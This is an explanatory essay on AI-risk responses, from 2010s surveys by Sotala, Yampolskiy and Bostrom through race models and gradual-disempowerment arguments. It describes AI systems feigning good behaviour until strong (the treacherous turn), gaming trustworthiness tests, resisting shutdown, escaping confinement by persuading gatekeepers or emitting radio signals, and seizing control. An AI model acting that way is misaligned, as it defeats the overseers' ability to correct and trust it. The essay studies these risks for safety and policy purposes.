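# How governance and other societal responses to AI risk regained standing after 2014

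## Which responses to AI risk did the surveys of 2012–2014 favour, and why?

Research on catastrophic AI risk studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might seriously harm people on a global scale, and how people could prevent it. The worry is old, but until the early 2010s the proposed remedies were scattered across philosophy journals, conference papers, popular books and blog posts. Two works then organised them. Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviewed some 300 works and gave a verdict on each family of proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), which came out as a report in 2013 and later in a physics journal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, addressed the narrower question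 of what a project can do about the machine it is building, and listed his answers in the ninth chapter of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014). The two works are nearly independent, because Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their text before Bostrom's book appeared and, as they say in a footnote, had no time to take account of it.

Both works concern AI that did not exist when they were written. The survey deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, including ones new to it. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and much of the disagreement about remedies stems from disagreement about its speed. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but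 slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them and correcting mistakes. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Bostrom says such a system would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival, court or government could restrain it.

Both arguments apply even to an AI without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a system that pursues its goals efficiently will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. It is hard to write down goals that would make this harmless. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine programmed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they prefer whatever is easiest to supply. Researchers now use the word "alignment" to mean making an AI system's own goals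 and behaviour match what people intend. The control problem is the wider question of how the makers of an AI more capable than themselves can make sure, by any means, that it does what they want.

Bostrom also thinks ordinary caution would fail with a system capable of strategic planning. Engineers test most technologies in a laboratory or a small field trial, release them gradually, and stop if something goes wrong. But a system whose goals conflict with those of its makers has reason to behave well while it is weak and to act on its goals only once nobody can stop it, a pattern he calls the treacherous turn. A clean record in testing would then be poor evidence about later behaviour. So the project must have its method of control in place before the system becomes superintelligent, and the method must work in the first such system. This argument rules out the cycle of trial, accident and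 correction that governments use for much of their regulation of dangerous products.

### How the two works sort the proposals

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide responses to AI risk into societal proposals, external constraints and internal constraints. Societal proposals act on laws, institutions and people. They include doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities and giving up the technology. External constraints limit an AGI from outside, chiefly by confining it. Internal constraints are part of the AGI's design, either in its goals or in deliberate weaknesses that make it easier to contain. The classes are compatible, and Sotala and Yampolskiy allow that the best course may combine several proposals.

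Bostrom describes two classes of methods for controlling a superintelligence, both carried out by the engineers who build it. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its methods are boxing (cutting the system off from the world), incentives (placing it where it has reason to cooperate), stunting (limiting its faculties or information) and tripwires (tests that shut it down at signs of danger). Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Direct specification means writing out the goals or rules explicitly, and domesticity means giving the system modest ambitions. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure by which the system works out the right values for itself. Augmentation means starting with a mind that has acceptable motives, such as a human one, and making it smarter.

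Bostrom's taxonomy has no category for laws or regulators, and it includes society only as one kind of incentive. This is because he separates the sponsor's problem of controlling the people who build the AI from the project's problem of controlling the AI itself. He thinks standard management techniques, such as background checks, independent monitors and auditors, are enough for the first problem. He thinks the second problem needs new techniques, so his taxonomy covers only methods for that problem.

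### What the survey recommended

Sotala and Yampolskiy name regulation, merging with machines, confinement, question-answering AI and motivational weaknesses as the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they name value learning and human-like architectures.

Most of the medium-term proposals are ways to gain time. The main form of merging with machines is uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. This might let people keep pace with AGIs for a while, but AGIs would probably outperform uploaded people in the end. Confinement is useful as a first line of defence, and Sotala and Yampolskiy would like cheap, ready-made software for it, so that a team which built an AGI by surprise could at least box it quickly. They also worry that a team running an elementary confinement routine may think it has done enough. An oracle AI only answers questions, but owners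 who compete on speed have a reason to turn it into an agent. Automated trading had already removed people from split-second decisions, and armed forces were moving from weapons that wait for a human order to weapons that a human merely supervises. Motivational weaknesses that designers could give an AGI include a strong preference for the near future, goals that are easy to satisfy, and indifference to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives fixed to its own hardware.

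In value learning, designers give the machine a range of candidate descriptions of what people want, each with a probability, instead of writing human values into it directly. The machine then searches for the description that best fits human preferences. Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer this approach because every explicit moral theory they examine, from Asimov's laws of robotics to classical utilitarianism, leaves out something people care about. They also list serious obstacles. People's desires change and contradict one another, and people have desires about their desires, as when an addict wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Some versions would require modelling the values of everyone on Earth, which may be computationally infeasible. AGIs modelled on humans look easier to make but less reliable, and less human-like designs might outcompete them. Sotala and Yampolskiy rule out training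 an AGI by rewards alone, because that works only while people can stop the system from seizing control of the reward.

The two horizons differ because boxes, oracles and built-in weaknesses may help a careful team but do not stop a careless one. According to the survey, there is also near consensus that external constraints are useless against a truly superintelligent system. In the long run, therefore, someone has to be able to guarantee the safety of an AGI that acts freely.

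Sotala and Yampolskiy still saw a role for governance. They end their discussion of regulation by declaring themselves "generally supportive", and they put regulation first in their medium-term list. In their closing summary they are cooler, writing that regulation "could also help to somewhat reduce AGI risk". But the measure they endorse as the primary solution is more funding for research into safe AGI, which their own chart classes as a societal proposal, under the heading on regulating research. Their long-term hope is technical, but reaching it depends on public policy, or at least on someone funding the research.

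The survey rejects doing nothing, which it argues requires confidence in at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that no useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. It finds none of the four safe to rely on. It finds no precedent for relinquishment, the abandonment of the technology, with any general, multi-use technology, and does not consider it "a viable class of proposals". It also rejects limits on computer hardware, though it reports the observation that chip-making depends on a few expensive factories which a regulator could easily find. Finally, it declines to make integration a priority.

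### The two-part argument against integration

Integration means fitting AGIs into human legal and economic institutions so that they have reason to keep the rules. Its main advocate in the survey is the economist Robin Hanson, who likens people and AGIs to older and younger generations. Young workers could in principle band together and take the wealth of the retired, but they don't, and AGIs might likewise let humanity live on its savings. On this view, what AGIs want matters less than whether they are law-abiding enough to respect human property. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, gives Hanson's reasoning: people trust their neighbours because common institutions keep the peace, not because they feel sure they share the same values.

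Sotala and Yampolskiy raise two objections to integrating AGIs into society. First, they say integration works only in a soft takeoff, because a small group of AGIs that quickly gained the power to control the world would leave no time for gradual adjustment. Second, they argue that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values in any environment, since high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so society must be able to hold the uncooperative ones in check. People equipped with narrow AI could not do this alone, because even a soft takeoff would in time give AGIs great power. The enforcers would have to include AGIs that already conform to human values, which advocates of integration had hoped to do without. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that effort should for now go into designing safe AGI, because the right design could bring a good outcome even in a hard takeoff.

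The point about speed is close to true by definition. If a hard takeoff is one in which an AGI controls the world within a few years, no gradual response can work in it. The argument therefore depends on how likely such a takeoff is, and the survey describes how one could happen without estimating its probability. Cheap computers may already be available when the software arrives, machines may design ever faster machines, or AGIs may improve their own intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy say only that there is a "reasonable chance" of a hard takeoff. They also broadened the definition they borrowed, from months or less to a few years, because society might need longer than months to react. More futures therefore count as hard takeoffs, and integration fails in all of them.

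They have one good argument for caution even if a takeoff starts slowly, which is that it may be soft for a decade and then turn hard. As AI takes over parts of AI research, the parts that still need people become the bottleneck. Halving the human share at most doubles the speed, which looks manageable, but cutting it from 50% to 1% could multiply the speed many times over. They put the gain at ninety-nine times, though the rule they cite gives at most fifty. Institutions built during the slow phase might then give a false sense of security.

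The point about enforcement has more steps, and the last is the weakest. It does not follow from the inability of people to enforce rules alone that the other enforcers must share human values. AGIs might keep order among themselves because order pays, which is Hanson's whole idea. Sotala and Yampolskiy have a reply, though they make it elsewhere in the survey. Mutual restraint protects parties of roughly equal power, and people might not remain one of them. Trade would not save them either. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which a horse could still find work no longer paid for its feed. Cleverer traders could also strip people of their assets through a series of bargains that broke no law. I take this to be the strongest material in the survey against integration, though

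 the psychological evidence they add is thin. Studies in which people who feel powerful devalue the weak are studies of people.

A second gap in the argument against integration is how safe an enforcer has to be. "Value-conforming" suggests a machine that could be trusted with anything, but policing might require trusting it with only one job. In its pages on regulation, the survey describes AI inspectors of this kind, which check compliance with a treaty and can communicate nothing except violations. The argument doesn't address whether anyone could build a reliable inspector without first solving most of alignment, which was an open question. Even if AGIs eventually outgrow human enforcement, enforcement could still be useful before then. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that boxes and oracles have this kind of interim value, and it is not obvious why they don't say the same of courts and contracts.

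The inference about priorities depends on the kind of takeoff. A safe design could bring a good outcome without any integration if it works and the safe AGI comes to dominate, but it would not be enough in a soft takeoff with many AGIs from many makers. Sotala and Yampolskiy say early in the survey that it does not help if only some AGIs are safe, and that any full solution needs a mechanism to make nearly all of them safe or keep the rest from doing harm. So in the one kind of takeoff where integration could work, safe design would need something like it as well. Their conclusion allows for this. They expect research on safe AGI to supply the constraints that would make integration possible later, so they postpone integration more than they reject it.

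Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines a billionaire who endows a charitable foundation. Even if she fails to shape its aims, the foundation will obey the law, pay its staff acceptably and keep outsiders content, because it would suffer otherwise. Such incentives could restrain a superintelligence only under a balance of power, he argues, since legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage. Social integration is therefore unreliable in fast or medium takeoffs where the winner takes all. A slow takeoff might produce several comparable powers by itself; otherwise somebody would have to deliberately synchronise the competing projects.

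Bostrom calls even a stable balance of power among AIs imperfect, but his complaint is milder than the one in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. In his view, an AI held in check by others would still use its share of influence for arbitrary ends, like a foundation whose mission came from a random word generator. He calls this "not a species-level threat, but surely a wasted opportunity". Sotala and Yampolskiy fear that people reduced to negligible power might not survive the arrangement. On Bostrom's account, a stable balance of power might be good enough for anyone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe.

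### Regulation: support, with doubts

The regulatory proposals in the survey were already fairly concrete. Yampolskiy had suggested review boards for AGI research, modelled on those for medical and social science, with powers ranging from supervision to bans. The jurist Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review dangerous research projects and forbid those that created undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan was a treaty requiring states to regulate or suspend any line of research that a body of experts judged to have reached a "reasonable level of concern". Others opposed such control and wanted governments to pay for safety research instead.

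Sotala and Yampolskiy collect many reasons to doubt that regulating AGI would work, most often the difficulty of verification. AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and several writers thought a state could develop it in secret. Inspectors would also need to know what to look for, and nobody had managed to draw a line between narrow AI and AGI. Mass surveillance might make verification easier, but Sotala and Yampolskiy think its ethical and political problems are too serious to justify it for AGI risk alone. They note, however, that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest monitoring might detect.

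Races are another problem. AGI could give the first country to build it an immense economic and military advantage, so restraint by one country may spur on the others, and a single nation's refusal could undo an agreement. James Miller, an economist in the survey, thought that the prospect of losing the race could provoke a nuclear first strike. He also thought that the more companies there are developing AGI, the more each will reason that if it declines a risk, another will take it.

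Domestic politics adds further obstacles. Established interests would lobby to speed AGI up or hold it back for reasons unrelated to safety. Legislation lags behind technology, and rules on the uses of AI would probably not reach basic research. Developers who thought the fears overblown might follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The worst obstacle could be timing, because governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a feat that made the prospect of AGI plain to everyone, and full human-level AGI might then arrive before diplomats had finished negotiating.

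Despite these doubts, Sotala and Yampolskiy favour regulation. They argue that states have successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement and that an AGI arms race is among the worst scenarios, so regulation is worth attempting even if it seems unlikely to succeed. They admit that they do not know which form of regulation would work best. The evidence on both sides is light, mostly historical analogy and the judgement of individual writers, with no systematic comparison of past treaties. Several of the doubts also concern the circumstances of around 2012, which could change without any new argument, more than regulation itself. Mainstream academics did not then regard AGI as a serious threat, development looked cheap and easy to hide, and there was no threshold that a law could specify.

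### Did Bostrom treat capability control as temporary?

Bostrom largely treats capability control as a temporary or supplementary measure. He says tripwires can serve as a "temporary safeguard" during development, but doubts that they could constrain a full superintelligence. He tends to describe the other methods with words such as "auxiliary" and "adjunct". Chapter 12, on giving an AI values, starts from the premise that capability control cannot be permanent, according to a blog summary of that chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020). People must therefore get the system to adopt values it will keep following.

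Boxing is easy, fits many designs and is unlikely to backfire, but he regards physical confinement as "icing on the cake". Even a machine with no arms and no network connection might produce radio signals by shuffling electrons in its own circuits. Metal mesh would block those signals, but there may be similar holes nobody has thought of. To be useful, a boxed system must also communicate with somebody, and human gatekeepers are not secure against a superhuman persuader. Stunting is hard to get right because an AI that is stunted too little may work out how to make itself smarter, while one that is stunted too much is just ordinary software and leaves some other project to build the dangerous system.

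The most detailed incentive scheme rewards the AI with secret number sequences, or tokens, which its designers have made it value for their own sake. The next token is worth 99% of all the value still open to the AI, the following one 99% of what then remains, and so on. Bostrom claims that the AI will always cooperate if rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation a risk below 1%. This holds by a narrow margin, assuming that a lost token ends the rewards. If the remaining value is 1, cooperation yields more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone, while rebellion yields at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even if everything afterwards goes perfectly. The scheme also requires the AI to trust its operators to deliver the tokens, which it may not, and the operators to be able to tell whether its actions are actually in their interest.

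Tripwires depend even more clearly on people. A project can monitor an AI's behaviour, abilities or internal processes, and can set traps such as a fake network port that triggers a shutdown. If impatient managers then restart the system after a token change, Bostrom writes, they have gained no safety, however well the tripwire worked. He makes this point about organisations in a chapter on engineering and does not pursue it there.

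*Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to a slowdown of AI research. All of these are useful while people look for something better, but help little once a less careful developer builds an unconstrained system. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might do enough useful work to bring about a more stable situation.

Bostrom still saw problems with motivation selection. Direct specification may face insuperable obstacles, because every term in a rule such as "do not harm a human being" needs a definition that holds up in cases its writers never imagined. Domesticity looks more feasible, but someone must still define a small impact in a way that matches human standards. Augmentation is unavailable for an AI built from scratch, and Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, adds that it might magnify any flaws in the original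 mind. Bostrom is most favourable to indirect normativity, since it would hand much of the difficult thinking to the superintelligence, but it is also the least specified of the four methods in Bostrom's chapter.

Bostrom also declines to rank the methods from best to worst. Some can be combined and others can't, so a project has to choose a set of compatible methods. Even an insecure method may be worth adding if it takes little effort and doesn't interfere with a better one. Discussing an AI that is both boxed and designed not to want to escape, he remarks that several independent safety mechanisms should, other things being equal, improve the odds of success. The book thus treats layering as a supplement to good motives.

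Bostrom discusses competition and cooperation mainly in chapter 14, "The strategic picture", which has sections on the perils of the race dynamic and the benefits of collaboration, and a box on a "risk-race to the bottom". The chapter also covers differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In chapter 9 he only touches on competition, noting that projects with tight budgets or in a close race may skimp on safeguards against their own staff, with potentially catastrophic results. The same pressure would presumably affect the use of boxes and tripwires. Whether anyone uses the methods in chapter 9 therefore depends on conditions that Bostrom discusses five chapters later. A reader who stops at chapter 9's summary table finds eight control methods and no mention of treaties, regulators or agreements between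 developers. A few years later, Bostrom (2017) listed control and governance together in a set of slides, which gave three tasks for making a good outcome more likely, namely to solve intelligence, solve scalable control and solve the AI governance problem.

The verdicts of the two works, response by response, were these:

| Response | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Bostrom | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
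| Regulation of research | Generally supportive; promising in the medium term | Not among the chapter 9 methods | An arms race is among the worst outcomes, but verification, lobbying and slow legislation stand in the way |
| Funding for safe-AGI research | Primary solution | Not among the chapter 9 methods | Other responses, integration included, need safe AGIs |
| Collaboration between projects | Desirable, hard to achieve | Treated in chapter 14 | Racing developers take more risks |
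| Integration into law and the economy | Not a current priority | Unreliable in fast or medium takeoffs | Needs a soft takeoff, a balance of power and trustworthy enforcers |
| Relinquishment, including hardware limits | Not viable | Not among the chapter 9 methods | No precedent for a general, multi-use technology |
| Merging with machines | Promising in the medium term | Augmentation: unavailable for a newly built AI | Buys time; AGIs probably outpace uploaded people |
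| Confinement | Promising in the medium term, with caution | Auxiliary | Fails against superintelligence; owners have reasons to open the box |
| Question-answering AI | Stepping stone | Easier to control than freer systems | Easily turned into an agent; gives its operator great power |
| Stunting and tripwires | Some forms discussed under confinement | Auxiliary or temporary | Limits usefulness; depends on how managers respond |
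| Motivational weaknesses and reward schemes | Useful, never alone | Possible, with unsolved problems | Competition tempts owners to remove them; the AI must trust its operators |
| Mutual policing by AGIs | A variant of internal constraints | No verdict in chapter 9 | Most of the AGIs must already be safe |
| Several safeguards together | Allowed for; proposals can combine | Worth adding where cheap | Independent mechanisms improve the odds |
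| Value learning | Most reliable in the long term, if it can work | Indirect normativity: very important | Captures the complexity of human values; may prove intractable |
| Human-like architectures | Less reliable, possibly easier | No verdict in chapter 9 | Small deviations may matter; more efficient designs may win |

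## What does the structural view of risk add to accidents and misuse?

By 2019 people who worked on AI policy usually sorted its dangers into accidents, in which an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm. The control problem, which occupied Bostrom and much of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, is an accident problem on the largest scale. Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, thought this sorting left out a great deal. Their *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) objects that both views look only at the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that step, with guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous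 tools and punishment for culprits.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act, and how those incentives in turn change the technology. Structural risk arises in this way, even when nobody is malicious or careless. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents supposes that a more patient engineer would have prevented the harm, and someone who thinks in terms of misuse supposes that a better-intentioned user would have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that in many situations changing one agent's conduct would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

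Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as a historical example. European armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive and uncertain powers into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

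AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by changing the incentives states face, even if no AI system failed and no autonomous weapon took part. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back. Better collection and processing of data might let one state find the missiles and submarines that another has hidden. The second state would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Similarly, if AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders, governments might have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly. These were conjectures in 2019, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of the nuclear case remained to be seen.

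Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a real case, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, to show the opposite effect, of structure on AI. Commentators first blamed brittle computer vision, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained. Legislatures, agencies and courts can alter such pressures within a country through regulation and liability, but no authority can do the same between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob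 Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

### Two developers and one prize

Some arithmetic makes the counterfactual clearer. The following case is an illustration, and its figures are invented. Two developers race for a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the probability of an accident is 5%. If both are hasty, each still wins half the time, but the probability of an accident is 30%. If only one is hasty, it wins 90% of the time and the probability is 25%. An accident costs each of them 8, whoever caused it, and the winner gets the prize either way. A developer's expected payoff is then:

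| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Developer is hasty | 9 − 2 = 7 | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 |

Each developer does better by being hasty, whatever the other does. So both are hasty and each expects 2.6, although each would expect 4.6 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and developers can end up in it even if both judge the danger correctly. If only one becomes careful, the risk falls from 30% to 25%, its own payoff drops from 2.6 to −1, and its rival's rises to 7. A rule that requires both to be careful cuts the risk to 5% and leaves both better off. An investigator would correctly trace nearly every accident in this world to a hasty team, but replacing that team would achieve little.

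The result depends on how much a developer loses in an accident. Against a careful rival, haste adds 4 to the expected prize and 20 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is below 20. Against a hasty rival, it adds the same 4 but only 5 points of risk, so it is worthwhile up to a loss of 80. Between those two values, each developer would choose care if it trusted the other to do the same, and haste if it didn't. Mutual care and mutual haste are then both stable, and the developers need assurance about each other to settle on care. A rule can provide that assurance, but so might inspection or a credible promise.

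*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma picture. It argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, because advocates of racing underrate the dangers and may overrate the prize, and because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the example, the loss would be bigger than 8 and the prize perhaps smaller than 10. This weakens the case for racing, but two developers who both accepted the argument could still race if each doubted the other. The 8 also covers only the developer's own loss. Society's loss might be far larger, and a liability rule that made developers bear more of it could raise the 8 above 20 without telling anyone how to build AI.

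A little behavioural evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. Companies have boards, lawyers and regulators that players in an idealised game do not, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in the industry.

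### The race model of 2013

The race argument predates Zwetsloot and Dafoe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which came out the year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, presents a formal model of teams competing to finish the first AI. The argument came from the same small circle as the two early surveys. According to MIRI, the Berkeley institute where Sotala worked, Shulman contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow there. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already written together about arms races and an intelligence explosion.

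In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can raise its score more by dropping precautions than by being more capable.

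Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by deviating alone. They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. It loses ε/n from the added risk in cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), capped at 1, and a probability of disaster of 1 − µ/(en).

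If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes more risk when a rival is close behind.

With µ = 1, which means that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

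| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. More information does too, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no reason to take extra risks, and a leader that can't see its pursuer isn't frightened into taking them. The danger falls a great deal when skill matters more. If µ doubles to 2, with two teams at full enmity, the three probabilities fall to 0%, 33% and 42%. However, extra teams lower the danger when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own strength, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

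Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour approaches in which taking reckless risks brings little advantage. Their other remedies are trust between nations and groups, shared discoveries, common aims, joint projects and mergers. These are societal responses, and Bostrom was recommending them while he compiled a list of control methods that omitted them.

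Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. It assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, that the first AI decides the outcome, that safety always reduces speed at the same rate, and that no team can watch another and respond over time. Its result about information is probably the most fragile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Perpetual racing is sustainable when the risk is low but not when it is high. However, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep going slower. Ignorance of each other's capabilities may therefore protect teams in a single race but harm teams that are trying to hold each other to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they warn that secrecy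 can get in the way of trust and agreements.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly broadened the race argument. The 2013 model assumes that the race ends in one decisive AI, while their perspective covers ordinary products, existing weapons, and harms that involve no race. The following year, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed unsafe development races as a "hazardous social condition", which makes other failures more likely, such as the deployment of a system whose misalignment nobody has recognised.

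### Losing control without a takeover

Every race described so far ends in an accident at a particular moment. Several writers then asked whether humanity could lose control of its future without such a moment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that failure would probably not resemble the standard image of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators. He tells a story in two parts instead.

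The first part concerns measurement. Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can score over short periods, but much of what people want is hard to score. Reducing reported crimes is easier than reducing crime, and raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well. A police force with ever better tools for lowering complaints will at first prevent more crime, but later it will get better results by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people can notice such problems and fix the measure, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and need trial and error of their own. Christiano expects pushes for reform, and perhaps some states that "really put on the brakes", but he thinks those states would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

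In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They score well because good performance gains them influence, and any test of trustworthiness rewards the systems that appear most trustworthy. They behave well until some shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, leaves people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but spread over a whole economy. Shulman pointed out in a comment that readers were taking the story to be gentler than it is, because by the end AI systems would also control the military force and people could not win a fight with them. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the most likely danger as a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

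Christiano attributes all this to a failure to align AI systems with what their users intend, so he still sees the main remedy as technical. Andrew Critch, another researcher on existential risk, moved further from that view. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that automates management. Companies that adopt it outpace those that don't, and the most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and courts find no harm to consumers because goods are plentiful and cheap. Eventually these companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. Critch retells the story twice with the same ending, first with engineers automated before managers, then with banks that keep up and governments that demand detailed reports. In this last version, some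 countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the strict ones follow or lose importance.

Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Two possible remedies are making every AI system averse to harming people and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

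Other alignment researchers doubt that the story needs a new category. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, and the shareholders wanted to stay alive, then an AI must have acted against them at some point, and the failure is ordinary misalignment. This is a good objection to the story as Critch tells it, but it does not cover every version. A manager can serve the owners of a coal company faithfully while the climate gets worse for everyone, including the owners, because no single company's restraint would change much. To resolve the disagreement, the two sides would have to settle whether faithful AI advisers would help their owners escape that trap or help them compete harder inside it.

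Kyle Kilian, of the Transformative Futures Institute, tried to turn such cases into a framework in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), which distinguishes structural causes that lead to AI hazards, AI systems that disturb structures, and feedback loops between the two. In one loop, intelligence analysts have far too much data, so they let an AI system pick out the patterns worth attention. Their findings flow back into the system and shape what it picks next, and after a time nobody can easily say whether the government or the system sets the priorities. In a second loop, the AI race leads the United States to limit chip exports to China, and the limits feed a black market and speed up China's own chip-making. That is a useful warning that a rule which binds only one side may sharpen the competition. But the framework predicts little, because it can accommodate nearly any event. Kilian's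 evidence consists of examples, and some of them, such as the effect of social media on the Brexit vote, rest on what he describes as wide belief.

The most developed version of the idea does not start by assuming that AI systems are misaligned. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that steady improvement in AI could permanently disempower humanity without any sudden jump in ability or coordinated bid for power. They first ask why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do. Part of the answer is explicit control, such as voting, strikes and consumer choice, but they think the larger part is that these systems have always depended on people. American consumer spending has stayed at around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP at around 60% for more than a century. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas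 earn money by providing it, and because the customer earns money by working too.

If machines do the work better, institutions no longer depend on people. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to firms that don't. People who expect automation invest less in human skills, which speeds it up. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. People could try to use one system to correct another, for example by voting for protection against economic loss, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI would spend some of their wealth on influencing politics and opinion. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines make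 more profitable use of the same resources.

Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper describes people meeting the fate of the British working horses in Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, and explains how institutions would let it happen. The survey began its case for catastrophic risk with gradual dependence and turned to a sudden takeoff second. In the gradual case, AGIs would do most jobs better than people, people would hand them more and more decisions, and in time those decisions would become hard to take back. The survey looked to value learning as a remedy, but Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

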